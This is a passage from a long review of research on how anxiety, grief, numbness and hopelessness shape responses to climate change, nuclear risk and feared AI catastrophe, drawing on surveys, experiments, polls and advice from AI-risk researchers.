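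Depression seems to be different again. In research that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, Amy Eisenberg and colleagues (1995) repeatedly asked people to choose between a safer and a riskier option. Sometimes the safer option required action, and sometimes it was the default. People who were generally anxious preferred the safer option, while depressed people preferred whichever option required no action. In a second study, anxious people were no more cautious than anyone else when choosing for another person, which suggests that their own feelings were making them cautious.

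This distinction matters when doing nothing is dangerous. An anxious homeowner who hears that the river is rising will probably move the furniture upstairs, while a depressed one may leave it where it is, even if she agrees that the house will flood. Eisenberg's result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that depression made anyone passive.

None of these experiments made anyone grieve. A sad article may lower a reader's mood for an afternoon, but it doesn't take away a future she had built her life around. Grief includes anger, guilt and fear as well as sadness. In 1980 a drunk driver killed Candace Lightner's thirteen-year-old daughter, and within months Lightner had founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which campaigned for tougher laws across the United States. Most bereaved parents don't start a national movement, and people hear about those who do, so her example shows only that deep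 grief doesn't have to make a person passive. It helped that her loss had already happened and that other families' losses could still be prevented.

### Climate distress and climate action

Climate change has let researchers study lasting emotions about a large threat. Caroline Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,000 people aged 16 to 25 in each of ten countries. Fifty-nine per cent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than half said it made them sad, anxious, angry or powerless. More than 45 per cent said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Fifty-six per cent agreed that humanity is doomed.

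These figures probably don't describe all young people. The participants belonged to a commercial online panel, and in countries such as Nigeria and India, people who can join one are likely to be better off and better educated than most. Some of those who agreed that "humanity is doomed" may be certain of extinction, while others may just be fed up with politicians. Participants could also report both sadness and anxiety, so the survey doesn't divide young people into a sad group and an anxious group.

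Samantha Stanley and colleagues (2021) used a survey of more than 5,000 Australians to try to separate three emotions about climate change, which they called eco-anxiety, eco-depression and eco-anger. People who felt more eco-anger tended to have better mental health, to do more for the climate in their own lives and to take part in more activism. People who felt more eco-anxiety or eco-depression tended to have lower well-being.

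This is weak evidence that campaigners should make people angry. Anger, anxiety and depression usually occur together, so the researchers estimated the effect of each while holding the others constant. As in the study by Lu and colleagues, the result describes people who are angrier than others with the same levels of anxiety and depression, and there may not be many of them. Activism could also cause the anger. Someone who joins a protest group meets people who blame oil companies and governments, and may become angrier and less lonely.

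In a 2025 meta-analysis covering more than 170,000 people in 27 countries, Clara Kühner and colleagues found that people with more climate anxiety tended to have worse well-being but also to do more about the climate. This is compatible with Stanley's results, because anxious people are often angry as well, and most of the studies couldn't show whether the anxiety came before the action. Concern about the climate could also cause both the anxiety and the action.

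Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned more than 59,000 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short interventions or a comparison group. One intervention presented scientific facts about climate change in the gloomy style of much news coverage, to make people feel bad. Others, for example, asked people to write a letter to someone in a future generation or to think about how climate change might affect them personally. The researchers then measured whether people believed in climate change, supported climate policies, were willing to share information on social media, and would work to plant trees. The work was a dull task of picking out certain numbers on a screen, and each page people finished paid for a real tree.

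The gloomy message raised people's willingness to share information by about 12 per cent, more than any other intervention, but it reduced the number of trees they earned. None of the eleven interventions increased tree-planting, and several reduced it, including some that weren't gloomy, so the result is weak evidence that gloom makes people talk about a problem instead of acting on it. Perhaps people who had already spent several minutes on an intervention were less willing to do another tedious task.

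Unlike a survey, the experiment shows that the message caused the change in sharing. But it doesn't identify which feeling was responsible, because frightening facts about the climate are often sad too. It also measured behaviour only within the same session. Someone who planted no trees that day may have joined a campaign a month later or forgotten the message.

### When a frightening message works

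In 1965 Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones reported an experiment in which they tried to persuade Yale students to get a tetanus injection. Some students read a frightening booklet about the disease and others read a milder one. The frightened students said they were more determined to have the injection, but they were no more likely to have it. Students were more likely to have it if their booklet also included a campus map with the health centre marked and instructions to plan when they would go. About 28 per cent of the students given these instructions had the injection, compared with about 3 per cent of those who weren't. Each of these groups had only about thirty students, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the difference is large.

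The students must already have known where the health centre was, so the instructions may have helped by turning a vague intention into a plan to go at a particular time.

In 1992, Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model, a general theory built around the importance of having something to do. According to the model, people who receive a warning first judge how serious the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they then judge whether the proposed response would work and whether they could carry it out.

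If she thinks the answer to both is yes, she tries to control the danger, for instance by having the injection. If she thinks the answer to either is no, she sees no way to reduce the danger, so she tries to control her fear instead. She may avoid the subject, decide that the danger has been exaggerated, or get angry with whoever warned her. A stronger warning then makes matters worse, because it adds to her fear without giving her a way to reduce the danger.

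Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) tested this and other theories in a meta-analysis of 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages had a modest positive effect, of 0.29 standard deviations, on what people thought, intended and did. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received a frightening message scored higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

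Messages that told people about an effective response had about twice the effect of those that didn't (0.43 compared with 0.21). This supports Witte's main recommendation. But her model also predicts that frightening people without telling them how to respond will backfire, and on average it didn't. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear made messages counterproductive. Messages worked better when they recommended a single action, such as having an injection, than one people had to keep up, such as dieting.

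Most of this research was about health, where people can usually do something about their own risk. An injection protects the person who has it even if nobody else does, but writing to a politician about nuclear weapons doesn't make the writer any safer unless a great many others write too and the politician listens. Someone who could easily write the letter may still doubt that it will do any good. Anyone warning of this kind of threat probably has to persuade people that others will join them, and has to ask for an effort that, like a diet, must be kept up, perhaps for decades. Anders wanted people to prevent nuclear war every day, forever.

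If someone already feels powerless, a campaigner who tells her the odds are worse than she thought may only frighten her further. He could do more to help her by describing a real occasion when ordinary people changed a policy.

### Numbness and large numbers

Many people feel almost nothing when they hear about a possible catastrophe. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of Hiroshima in 1962. Many told him they had stopped feeling anything soon after the explosion, although they knew people were dying around them. Lifton called this psychic numbing. He thought it protected survivors from being overwhelmed, but could last for years and cut them off from other people.

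Lifton later made the much bigger claim that people who had never been near an atomic bomb had also become numb to nuclear weapons. The survivors had seen terrible things and stopped responding to them. Someone in Ohio who never thinks about missiles may have suppressed his fear, or he may never have been afraid. We can't tell which from Lifton's interviews, because the survivors he interviewed plainly had something to shut out.

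The psychologist Paul Slovic gave a simpler explanation, which doesn't require trauma. He thinks feelings respond strongly to the first death and less and less to each further one, just as a candle makes a big difference in a dark room and hardly any in a bright one. In an experiment he published with David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues in 1997, people judged an aid programme that saved 4,500 lives to be more worthwhile in a refugee camp of 11,000 people than in one of 250,000.

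A simple formula shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the strength of a feeling F depends on the number of deaths N as

F = N^b

where b is less than 1. If b is 0.5, a hundred deaths feel only ten times as bad as one, and a million feel only a thousand times as bad. The true value of b surely differs between people and situations, and a single number can't capture the difference between a stranger's death and a daughter's.

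In an experiment on charity that Slovic published with Deborah Small and George Loewenstein in 2007, people who read about one hungry seven-year-old girl gave about twice as much as people who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans. But when Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2023) repeated the study online with about a thousand people, they found no such difference. The claim that one named victim moves people more than statistics do is therefore less well supported than its fame suggests. Still, probably no one feels a million times as sad about a million deaths as about one.

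*Risk Perception and Affect* (2006) distinguishes risk as feelings from risk as analysis, which means using logic and evidence to decide what to do about a danger. Someone whose feelings stop growing after the first few deaths can still use analysis to take the rest into account. Governments do so when they weigh the number of deaths a safer road junction would prevent against the money it would cost.

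### Avoiding thoughts of death

People might also avoid the subject of extinction because it reminds them that they will die. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about warnings that AI could kill everyone. It relies on terror management theory (Jeff Greenberg and colleagues, 1986). According to the theory, the thought of death causes such anxiety that people defend themselves by holding more tightly to their self-esteem and their culture's values. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that most people will dismiss a message about extinction once it has caught their attention.

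In a classic experiment published in 1989, Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues asked 22 Arizona judges to set bail for an imaginary woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first answered questions about their own deaths set an average bail of $455, compared with $50 for the others. The researchers concluded that thinking about death made the judges defend their moral values more fiercely.

Even if that is right, the result doesn't directly support the claim that people ignore warnings about extinction, because the judges didn't refuse to think about death and nobody was trying to warn them of a danger. Other results in this field have also been hard to reproduce. Many Labs 4, published in 2022, repeated another well-known experiment on thoughts of death at 21 laboratories and found no effect, though supporters of the theory disputed its analysis of the data.

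Tannenbaum's meta-analysis also poses a difficulty for the argument, because it found that frightening messages generally worked, and warnings about smoking and disease are often about death. But a smoker can quit, while someone who reads that everyone may die usually has no such remedy. Witte's model could therefore explain why that reader looks away, even if thoughts of death have no special effect.

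Trippenbach and colleagues give two other reasons why warnings of extinction might fail. People underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling, and they find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They admit that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, seems to be a counterexample, since it did affect public opinion. They answer that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That is plausible, but because those memories were full of death, it supports the point about familiarity much better than the point about death.

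They write as campaigners who want to mobilise the public, and several work for organisations that try to do so. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found extinction to be the weakest theme. But this result doesn't show why people responded weakly, since those who think extinction very unlikely would do so even if they had no fear of death.

### How people judge extinction

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the war that killed everyone would prevent all the generations that might have followed.

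Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) put a similar question to members of the public, using a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of people instead of 99. Most participants thought extinction would be bad and that humanity should try to prevent it. But fewer than a quarter agreed with Parfit that the greater difference was between 80 per cent dying and everyone dying.

Slovic's idea about large numbers would predict this. If b is 0.5 in a world of eight billion people, the death of 6.4 billion produces a feeling of 80,000 and the death of everyone produces about 89,000, so the last 1.6 billion deaths add only 12 per cent. But even someone who counted every death equally would think the first difference four times as large as the second, because four times as many people die. Most people's answers therefore show only that they are thinking about those who would be killed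 and not about those who would never be born, which isn't evidence that they are numb.

Schubert and colleagues tested this by giving people different versions of the question. In one version, a virus sterilised people instead of killing them, so that humanity would die out without anybody dying early. Nearly half of those given this version thought extinction was uniquely bad. About three-quarters thought so in another version, which said that humanity would have a very long and good future if it survived. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the wording must have caused the difference.

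It is less clear what the answers show about people's values. The participants may always have cared about future generations and needed a reminder, or they may have thought the future would probably be mediocre and changed their answers because the researchers told them to assume it would be wonderful. In the second case, people who expect a bleak century could consider extinction less bad without being numb or afraid of death. The participants also spent only a few minutes answering questions about an imaginary event, and none of them had to give anything up.

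Ruth had been picturing the future since her daughter was born, so she didn't need anyone to describe it. But she pictured only her daughter's adult life, so a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of people, including her daughter, might seem to her almost as terrible as extinction.

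## What people feel about advanced AI

A translator is upset because a machine now does most of her job. Her son worries that his degree will be worthless by the time he finishes it. Only she has lost something so far, but both might tell a pollster that they are concerned about AI, possibly without ever having thought about extinction.

AI threatens at least four things that people care about: their work and craft, their plans, the standing of human beings as the cleverest creatures around, and human survival. Some people have already suffered some of these losses:

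| What AI threatens | What some people have lost | What is still in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Work and craft** | A job, or the use of a skill | Whether they will find other work |
| **Life plans** | A plan they have given up | Whether a degree or a pension will pay off |
| **Human standing** | First place at go and other tasks | Whether people will stay better at anything |
| **Human survival** | Nothing so far | Whether people will live and stay in control |

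If people grieve over what they have lost and feel anxious about what is uncertain, AI's effects on work should cause both grief and anxiety, while its threat to human survival should cause mostly anxiety. Reports from workers, therapists and AI researchers roughly fit this pattern, though hardly anyone who collected them was looking for grief.

### Losing work to a machine

*Psychological impacts of AI-induced job displacement among Indian IT professionals* (Sharma, Deb and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 24 people whose employers had automated their jobs, left them without projects or moved them to less skilled work. One woman had built computer systems for ten years before her employer told her a bot was faster. "What am I then?" she asked. A designer panicked at every LinkedIn notification, and another woman woke at night wondering whether anyone would need her again.

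The first woman describes a loss and the other two describe a danger, but one person could easily feel both. Sharma and colleagues suggest that some of the workers were mourning things they feared would never come back, and cite Rando's work on anticipatory grief. This is their own interpretation, and they give it one sentence in a passage about anxiety.

The researchers deliberately looked for people whom AI had displaced, and one of their sample questions was about how the person's identity had changed. The interviews can therefore show what this kind of loss is like but not how common it is. Nineteen of the 20 experts who reviewed the themes endorsed the one about lost identity, but that only shows that the theme made sense to them.

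People often feel worthless after losing a job for any reason. Someone who loses her job in a recession can expect employers to want her skills again when it ends, but a worker replaced by AI may think nobody will ever want hers again, which makes her loss more like a bereavement.

People can also lose a craft while keeping their job. A programmer who loved writing code may now spend her days checking code that a machine wrote. Her salary hasn't changed, so her friends may not see that she has lost anything. Her grief would then be disenfranchised in Doka's sense.

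### Plans and human standing

People probably feel mostly anxiety about their plans, because they don't yet know how the plans will turn out. Younger people have more years of plans that AI could disrupt. According to Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are more wary of AI’s potential impact on society* (2026), 37 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 expected AI to affect them badly over the next twenty years, compared with 28 per cent of those aged 50 and over.

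Some AI researchers have already changed their plans. Soares no longer saves for retirement, which may mean he is grieving for his old age or only that he would rather have the money now. Researchers would have to ask people whether they grieve over abandoned plans, because Pew's figures cover only what people expect.

One of the clearest cases of sorrow over AI concerns the loss of human standing. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest go players in the world, by four games to one. He retired three years later, calling AI "an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told the *New York Times* that losing to it had meant, in a sense, that "my entire world was collapsing". He still had his fame and could play, but he had thought of go as an art at which people were the best.

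Other players have coped better. A computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and chess is more popular now than it was then. Most amateurs had never been first, and losing first place to a machine seems to cause grief mainly in people whose identity depended on it, as Richardson's account of grief would predict.

The same feeling can occur in people who have never competed with a machine. In a *Washington Post* article summarised by Infobae, Tracy Foose, a psychiatrist near San Francisco, says that part of us wants to insist that human creativity is far superior, but that we may feel less sure when we face the machine. This feeling is closer to injured pride than to grief, and it could pass within days.

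### Concern about AI in opinion polls

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults. Fifty-two per cent said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent felt both equally.

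Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT appeared, and the overall figure has hardly changed since. But the age groups have moved in different directions. The percentages who were more concerned than excited are:

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **18–29** | 31 | 42 | 55 |
| **30–49** | 34 | 48 | 51 |
| **50–64** | 41 | 59 | 47 |
| **65 and over** | 43 | 61 | 59 |

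Expectations about jobs may explain the rise in concern among young adults. The share of them who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years rose from 61 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, that share also rose slightly, from 69 to 72 per cent, but their concern fell. Perhaps they expect to retire before it affects them, or have got used to AI.

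Pew asked people to compare their concern with their excitement, so these figures don't measure anxiety. Someone who dislikes chatbots but sleeps well would be "more concerned than excited". Someone who is terrified of AI and also thrilled by it would say that she feels both equally. A questionnaire for generalised anxiety instead measures how often in the past two weeks a person has felt nervous or been unable to stop worrying.

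Pew did not offer grief as an answer either. Daniel and Ruth would probably give the same answer. Pollsters who survey people about AI rarely ask whether they feel sad or think they have lost anything.

Feelings about AI are also hard to track over time. Our World in Data points out that most surveys about AI are snapshots and that comparable figures over many years are rare. Two exceptions come from YouGov, which repeatedly asks Americans whether they worry about automation at work and whether robots will ever be more intelligent than people.

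### What polls find about extinction

Pollsters get very different results on extinction from AI depending on how they word the question. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that far fewer people, 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters, called extinction likely in a poll that ended in early June.

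The two results are compatible, since a person can be concerned about a danger that she thinks has a one in twenty chance of happening. But the second result is still odd, because voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than voters in general to name AI as one of their two most important issues. Only 6 per cent of all voters in that poll named AI. Of the 27 per cent who thought extinction likely, about 2 per cent of all voters named AI and 25 per cent did not. So roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction put AI among their top issues.

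Jain concludes that these voters don't care, but they could have other reasons for their answers. Someone may be frightened of extinction and still name the cost of food, because she thinks politicians can do something about food prices. Others may have called extinction "likely" to express a general pessimism, without expecting to die. It would help to know how many had lost sleep over it or changed anything in their lives.

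The most detailed question comes from a poll for Politico on 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 per cent of 2,064 American adults said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. A headline in The Express Tribune correctly reports that a majority see a risk, but those people differ widely on how large it is.

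If sorrow comes with certainty, the 17 per cent who picked the strongest answer are the most likely to be grieving. They would be about one in six American adults, so a pollster could easily find enough of them to ask. Some may be as frightened as Hume's prisoner, and others may have picked that answer because they were angry with technology companies.

Politics also affects the answers. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed (45 and 44 per cent). Both groups have lived through the same advances in AI, so these can't fully explain the difference. Liberals may trust the people now in charge of AI less than conservatives do. In Politico's poll, though, the left and the right were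 equally likely to say that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

### Jobs or runaway machines

Polls usually ask people about fears that the pollsters have chosen. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) let 330 Americans describe their own fears before showing them anyone else's. The participants came from an online panel and matched the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics.

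Participants mentioned losing jobs most often, 144 times. They mentioned misuse by companies or countries 66 times, misinformation 55 times, and AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times. Each participant could mention several fears, so these numbers count mentions rather than people. The paper's abstract says that "the public fears AI getting out of control" but doesn't mention jobs, which came up about three times as often.

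A later part of the study gives a different impression. Participants imagined the world in ten years' time and, from each of ten pairs of statements, chose the one they more wished people had spent money on. The statements were based on 20 hopes and 20 fears taken from interviews with prominent people in AI. "Prevent AI from destroying humanity" ranked sixth out of the 40.

People rarely bring up runaway AI themselves, but they rank preventing human extinction highly when someone suggests it. These responses are compatible, just as a woman asked about her fears for her health might mention her bad back and still choose to spend money on curing cancer. The participants had also read about the hopes and fears of at least five prominent people before ranking the statements, and some of what they read may have alarmed them.

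The participants also rated their fear from 0 to 10, where 10 meant "terrified", and their hope on a similar scale. On average, hope was 0.8 points higher than fear. (The paper's printed formula subtracts hope from fear, but positive scores in its text and charts mean more hope than fear.) Many participants could still have been terrified if others were very hopeful. Moreira and colleagues didn't ask about sadness, so they can't say whether the person who feared for her job had already lost it.

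### The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives". CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) quotes his prediction that AI "will be smart enough to kill us". That same month Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, published his own estimate of the chance that AI would kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for companies to slow down.

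Politico's poll can't show how the public reacted to Coxon's resignation, even though it began within days of it. There was no earlier round to compare it with, and people who told the pollsters that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity may have believed it for years. The resignation was also only one of several warnings in the news.

Many people already feared that AI would end the human race before the warnings of 2026. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about this, and 19 per cent were very concerned and another 27 per cent somewhat concerned. In a related poll, at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did. The 2023 results are hard to reconcile with Infobae's claim that fears of a superintelligence taking over had mostly been confined to specialists until Hubinger's post. The warnings of 2026 probably made the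 fear more vivid and easier to talk about.

Jenny and Justin Matthews, married therapists who treat anxiety, told CBS News that more of their clients were anxious about AI. Justin Matthews thought much of this anxiety came from uncertainty about jobs. He also described people so preoccupied with "what-if scenarios" that they were no longer present with their friends and families. Two students interviewed for the same report worried about society's reliance on AI and about privacy, and neither mentioned extinction.

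In The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, says she now regularly discusses fears about AI, even with clients who don't work in technology. She says she has never seen "an existential threat like this" in her career. The sociologist Sherry Turkle compares the mood to depression over climate change, in which people feel that something is badly wrong but that it would be futile to act.

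Turkle's comparison is one of the few remarks in these accounts that isn't mainly about anxiety. It seems to describe hopelessness more than grief, because the person has given up on changing anything but may not have lost anything yet. Therapists may also see grief and call it something else. If a laid-off designer says she can't stop thinking about AI, her therapist will probably record anxiety.

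These accounts can't show how many people are distressed. Reporters writing about AI anxiety look for therapists who have seen it, and those therapists' clients have already sought help. Clients may also talk about AI because it is in the news, as they might once have talked about a war or an election. Clinics could learn more by recording how often clients mention AI, what they say they have lost or might lose, and whether AI is why they came.

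### Measuring AI anxiety

The best-known questionnaire is the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang published in 2022. People respond to statements on a seven-point scale. According to the psychiatric review *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), the statements cover four subjects: learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, society's dependence on it, and machines that resemble people.

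Extinction isn't one of the four subjects, so an office worker who dreads the new software could get a higher total score than Daniel, who uses AI every day and thinks it may kill his family. Both would be anxious about AI, but they would need very different help. Ruth's score would be even harder to interpret, because grief isn't one of the subjects either.

Jo instead proposes five categories of anxiety, one of which is existential and catastrophic anxiety about the future. The others concern keeping up, losing one's job or role, distrust and loss of control, and what makes humans different from machines. These categories are a better guide to what a patient may fear. But the list treats losing a role only as a source of anxiety, so a psychiatrist using it could overlook a patient mourning a career that has already ended.

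AI anxiety isn't a recognised psychiatric diagnosis, and Jo argues against making it one too soon. The review treats it as a reaction to stress that can aggravate existing problems. Most of the studies in the review surveyed students, workers or technology users only once. In a Romanian study of 217 adults, for instance, stress from AI technology accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in anxiety. This modest link doesn't show that AI made anyone anxious, because anxious people may find new technology more stressful.

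People who know more about AI tend to be less anxious about it, and Jo recommends teaching patients how it works. This may well help the office worker, since learning to use a chatbot can relieve a fear of being left behind. But Coxon, Hubinger and Jurkovic know far more about AI than almost anyone, and it hasn't reassured them. Learning how little researchers understand about controlling a superintelligence might make a person more afraid.

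Clinicians also have difficulty judging when fear of a catastrophe is excessive. Jo asks them to decide whether a patient's fear is out of proportion to the actual threat. They can do this when the fear is clearly unfounded. But when a patient sees a 50% chance of disaster by 2030, and so does a researcher who tests AI systems, the clinician would do better to ask whether the patient is eating, sleeping and going to work.

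### The study in which almost everyone was afraid

Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024), in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, reported that among 300 people in Saudi Arabia, 96 per cent feared death, 92.7 per cent were anxious about meaninglessness, and 87.7 per cent felt guilt, which the researchers linked to possible disasters caused by AI. These figures seem too high to represent the public, since they would mean that AI had made nearly everyone anxious about the meaning of life by the end of 2023.

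The researchers used an existing questionnaire about existential anxiety, with 13 statements such as "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety". They only added a phrase about recent developments in AI before each statement. Someone who had worried about death since childhood might reasonably have answered yes regardless of the added phrase.

Nearly half of the participants (143 of 300) said they weren't aware of recent AI such as ChatGPT. The study counted all but 12 participants as fearing death, so it must have counted at least 131 of those 143 as fearing death in connection with developments they hadn't heard of.

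The scoring also raised the totals. Ninety per cent of participants agreed with the statement about thinking of death, and 62 per cent denied that they were prepared for it. The figure of 96 per cent seems to count everyone who gave an anxious answer to either statement. Other answers are hard to believe. Eighty-two per cent said no to "I know life has meaning". Some people may have misread the questionnaire, which was in English, or someone may have recorded the answers incorrectly.

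Alkhalifah and colleagues recruited participants through social media, and half were in their twenties, so the study can't establish how common a feeling is among Saudis, let alone people in general. It also can't show that AI caused any of the anxiety, because everyone answered the version of the questionnaire about AI. The researchers could have given half of the participants the original questionnaire. If those people had been just as afraid of death, AI would not have been the cause.

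### Hope, despair and the stages of AI grief

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Beth Singler drew on online and in-person fieldwork among groups interested in superintelligence and among transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. She described both existential hope and existential despair in their discussions of the future.

Hopeful and despairing people in these circles often both expect a superintelligence that will change everything. A transhumanist may look forward to it because he thinks it will cure ageing, while someone else expects it to kill her children. A pollster who asked only whether machines would surpass people would put them in the same group.

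Singler's work shows how such feelings fit into a person's wider view of the world, including how they think history will end. But she studied people who had sought out the subject before ChatGPT existed. Many of the voters who now say extinction is likely have never been to a transhumanist meeting, and may have thought about the question for less than a minute.

In his 2024 essay *The Five Stages of AI Grief*, the philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton argues that AI has upset people's picture of themselves, as Copernicus did by arguing that the earth was not the centre of the universe. He thinks people respond by going through Kübler-Ross's five stages of grief. Someone who insists that AI is nothing but hype, for example, may be in denial.

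The essay is most persuasive about human standing. Lee Sedol believed something had been lost, and a novelist or a mathematician might naturally feel the same. Some people probably dismiss AI because they can't bear the thought of a machine doing what they do.

But Bratton's scheme treats disagreement as a symptom of grief. Suppose a computer scientist says that language models don't understand what they write. She may be defending her pride, or she may have found that the models fail tests that anyone who understood the text would pass. Her feelings don't determine whether she is right about the models. Someone could also dismiss Bratton's acceptance as a way of avoiding fear, but that would be no better an argument.

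The evidence against stages in bereavement is a problem for him too, though he could reply that he means the stages only as a metaphor. A more serious objection is that his scheme assumes the change has already happened. That assumption is reasonable for go, but not for human survival, where Daniel's "bargaining" might still work.

### Whether feelings about AI change what people want done

Some critics worry that warnings about extinction distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as treating job applicants unfairly. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits.

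The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more throughout. So worrying more about one danger from AI doesn't seem to make people worry less about another, at least in the few minutes after reading a headline.

This is good evidence that messages can change concern, because participants were randomly assigned what to read. But the experiments compared headlines, not emotions. A headline about the end of humanity might make one reader afraid, another sad, and a third more willing to tick "concerned" without feeling much. Hoes and Gilardi also measured only the immediate effect, so we don't know whether it would last through a week of other news.

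Opinion about policy is easier to find. According to The Blaze, 48 per cent of people in Politico's poll wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. The poll also found that 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, so at least 15 per cent of the sample saw such a risk but didn't choose a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

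People can also want rules for AI without fearing extinction. Quinnipiac University found that 86 per cent of people supported independent safety standards for AI companies, while 73 per cent were concerned about human survival, so at least 13 per cent must have supported the standards without that concern. They may have been worried about fraud or their children's homework, or just thought that AI companies should have rules, as restaurants do.

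Justin Bullock and colleagues (2025) used a 2023 American survey to study who supports regulating AI. People who thought AI was riskier were more likely to favour slowing it down or banning some of it, as were people who trusted the government more. But people can believe AI is risky without being afraid of it. The researchers also can't tell from a single survey whether thinking AI was riskier made people support regulation. Distrust of big companies, for example, may lead someone both to think AI is risky and to want it regulated.

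Few studies so far have measured fear, sadness and hope about AI separately and related each to support for regulation. Experiments on other subjects suggest that fear would make people more cautious, but caution could lead someone either to support a pause in AI development because she is afraid of AI, or to oppose one because she is afraid that another country will build it first.

The effects of sadness are even harder to predict. The translator might campaign for a law to protect other translators, as bereaved parents have campaigned for safer roads. Or she might think that her profession is finished and that no law will bring it back. If she tells a pollster that she supports regulation, he will count her as a supporter even if she never acts on it.

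## How people live with the expectation of disaster

Much of the advice for people who expect an AI catastrophe comes from others who also expect one. On April Fool's Day 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published "Death with Dignity" on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. He meant nearly all of it. He thought humanity had almost no chance of surviving, and he suggested a way to keep working anyway. That month, Scammell and DivineMango (2022) began collecting such advice in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, and warned that what is great for one person may be bad for another.

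### Working when there is little hope

People who think that nothing they do has a decent chance of success often do nothing, as *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* explains in Yudkowsky's defence. A researcher may lie in bed, or take a well-paid job and spend the money on pleasure. Yudkowsky's remedy was to give people a goal they could reach. They should try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he measured by the log odds of survival:

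D = log₂ (p / (1 − p))

where p is the chance that humanity survives. Each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity:

| Chance of survival | With one more bit |
|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 0.2% |
| **5%** | 9.5% |
| **50%** | 67% |
| **90%** | 95% |

If progress is measured by how many times it multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster, someone who raises the chance from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent has achieved as much as someone who raises it from 50 to 67 per cent, since both roughly double the odds. Without this measure, the first person might feel that they had done nothing.

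Using the measure D instead of p, the chance of survival, doesn't change which plan is best, because anything that raises p also raises D. But it can hide how much good the work does. If the same effort always adds the same number of bits to D, a small effort changes p in proportion to p(1 − p). That quantity is largest at even odds, so effort would do the most good there. De Berker and colleagues used the same quantity to measure uncertainty, and their volunteers were most stressed at even odds. Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest when the odds seemed about even, had burned himself out to some degree, and was now trying a little less hard.

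He also warned against comforting assumptions. A researcher may tell herself that her plan must work because otherwise everyone is doomed. If she makes three such assumptions, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of being true, she is planning for a world that has less than a 1 per cent chance of being real.

Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" is mainly about hopelessness, and it assumes that disaster is almost certain. He is open about regretting the planet's death but says little about how to grieve for it.

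Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, agreed with Yudkowsky's strategy but found his phrase depressing. He preferred an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a losing player works out which cards could still save her (her "outs") and plays as if she will draw one. One reader objected that a card player knows what is in her deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, so betting everything on one known way may ruin others. Another reader defended Yudkowsky's version, arguing that people can often tell which of two plans is more dignified even when both seem to leave the chance of survival at zero.

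### Staying calm

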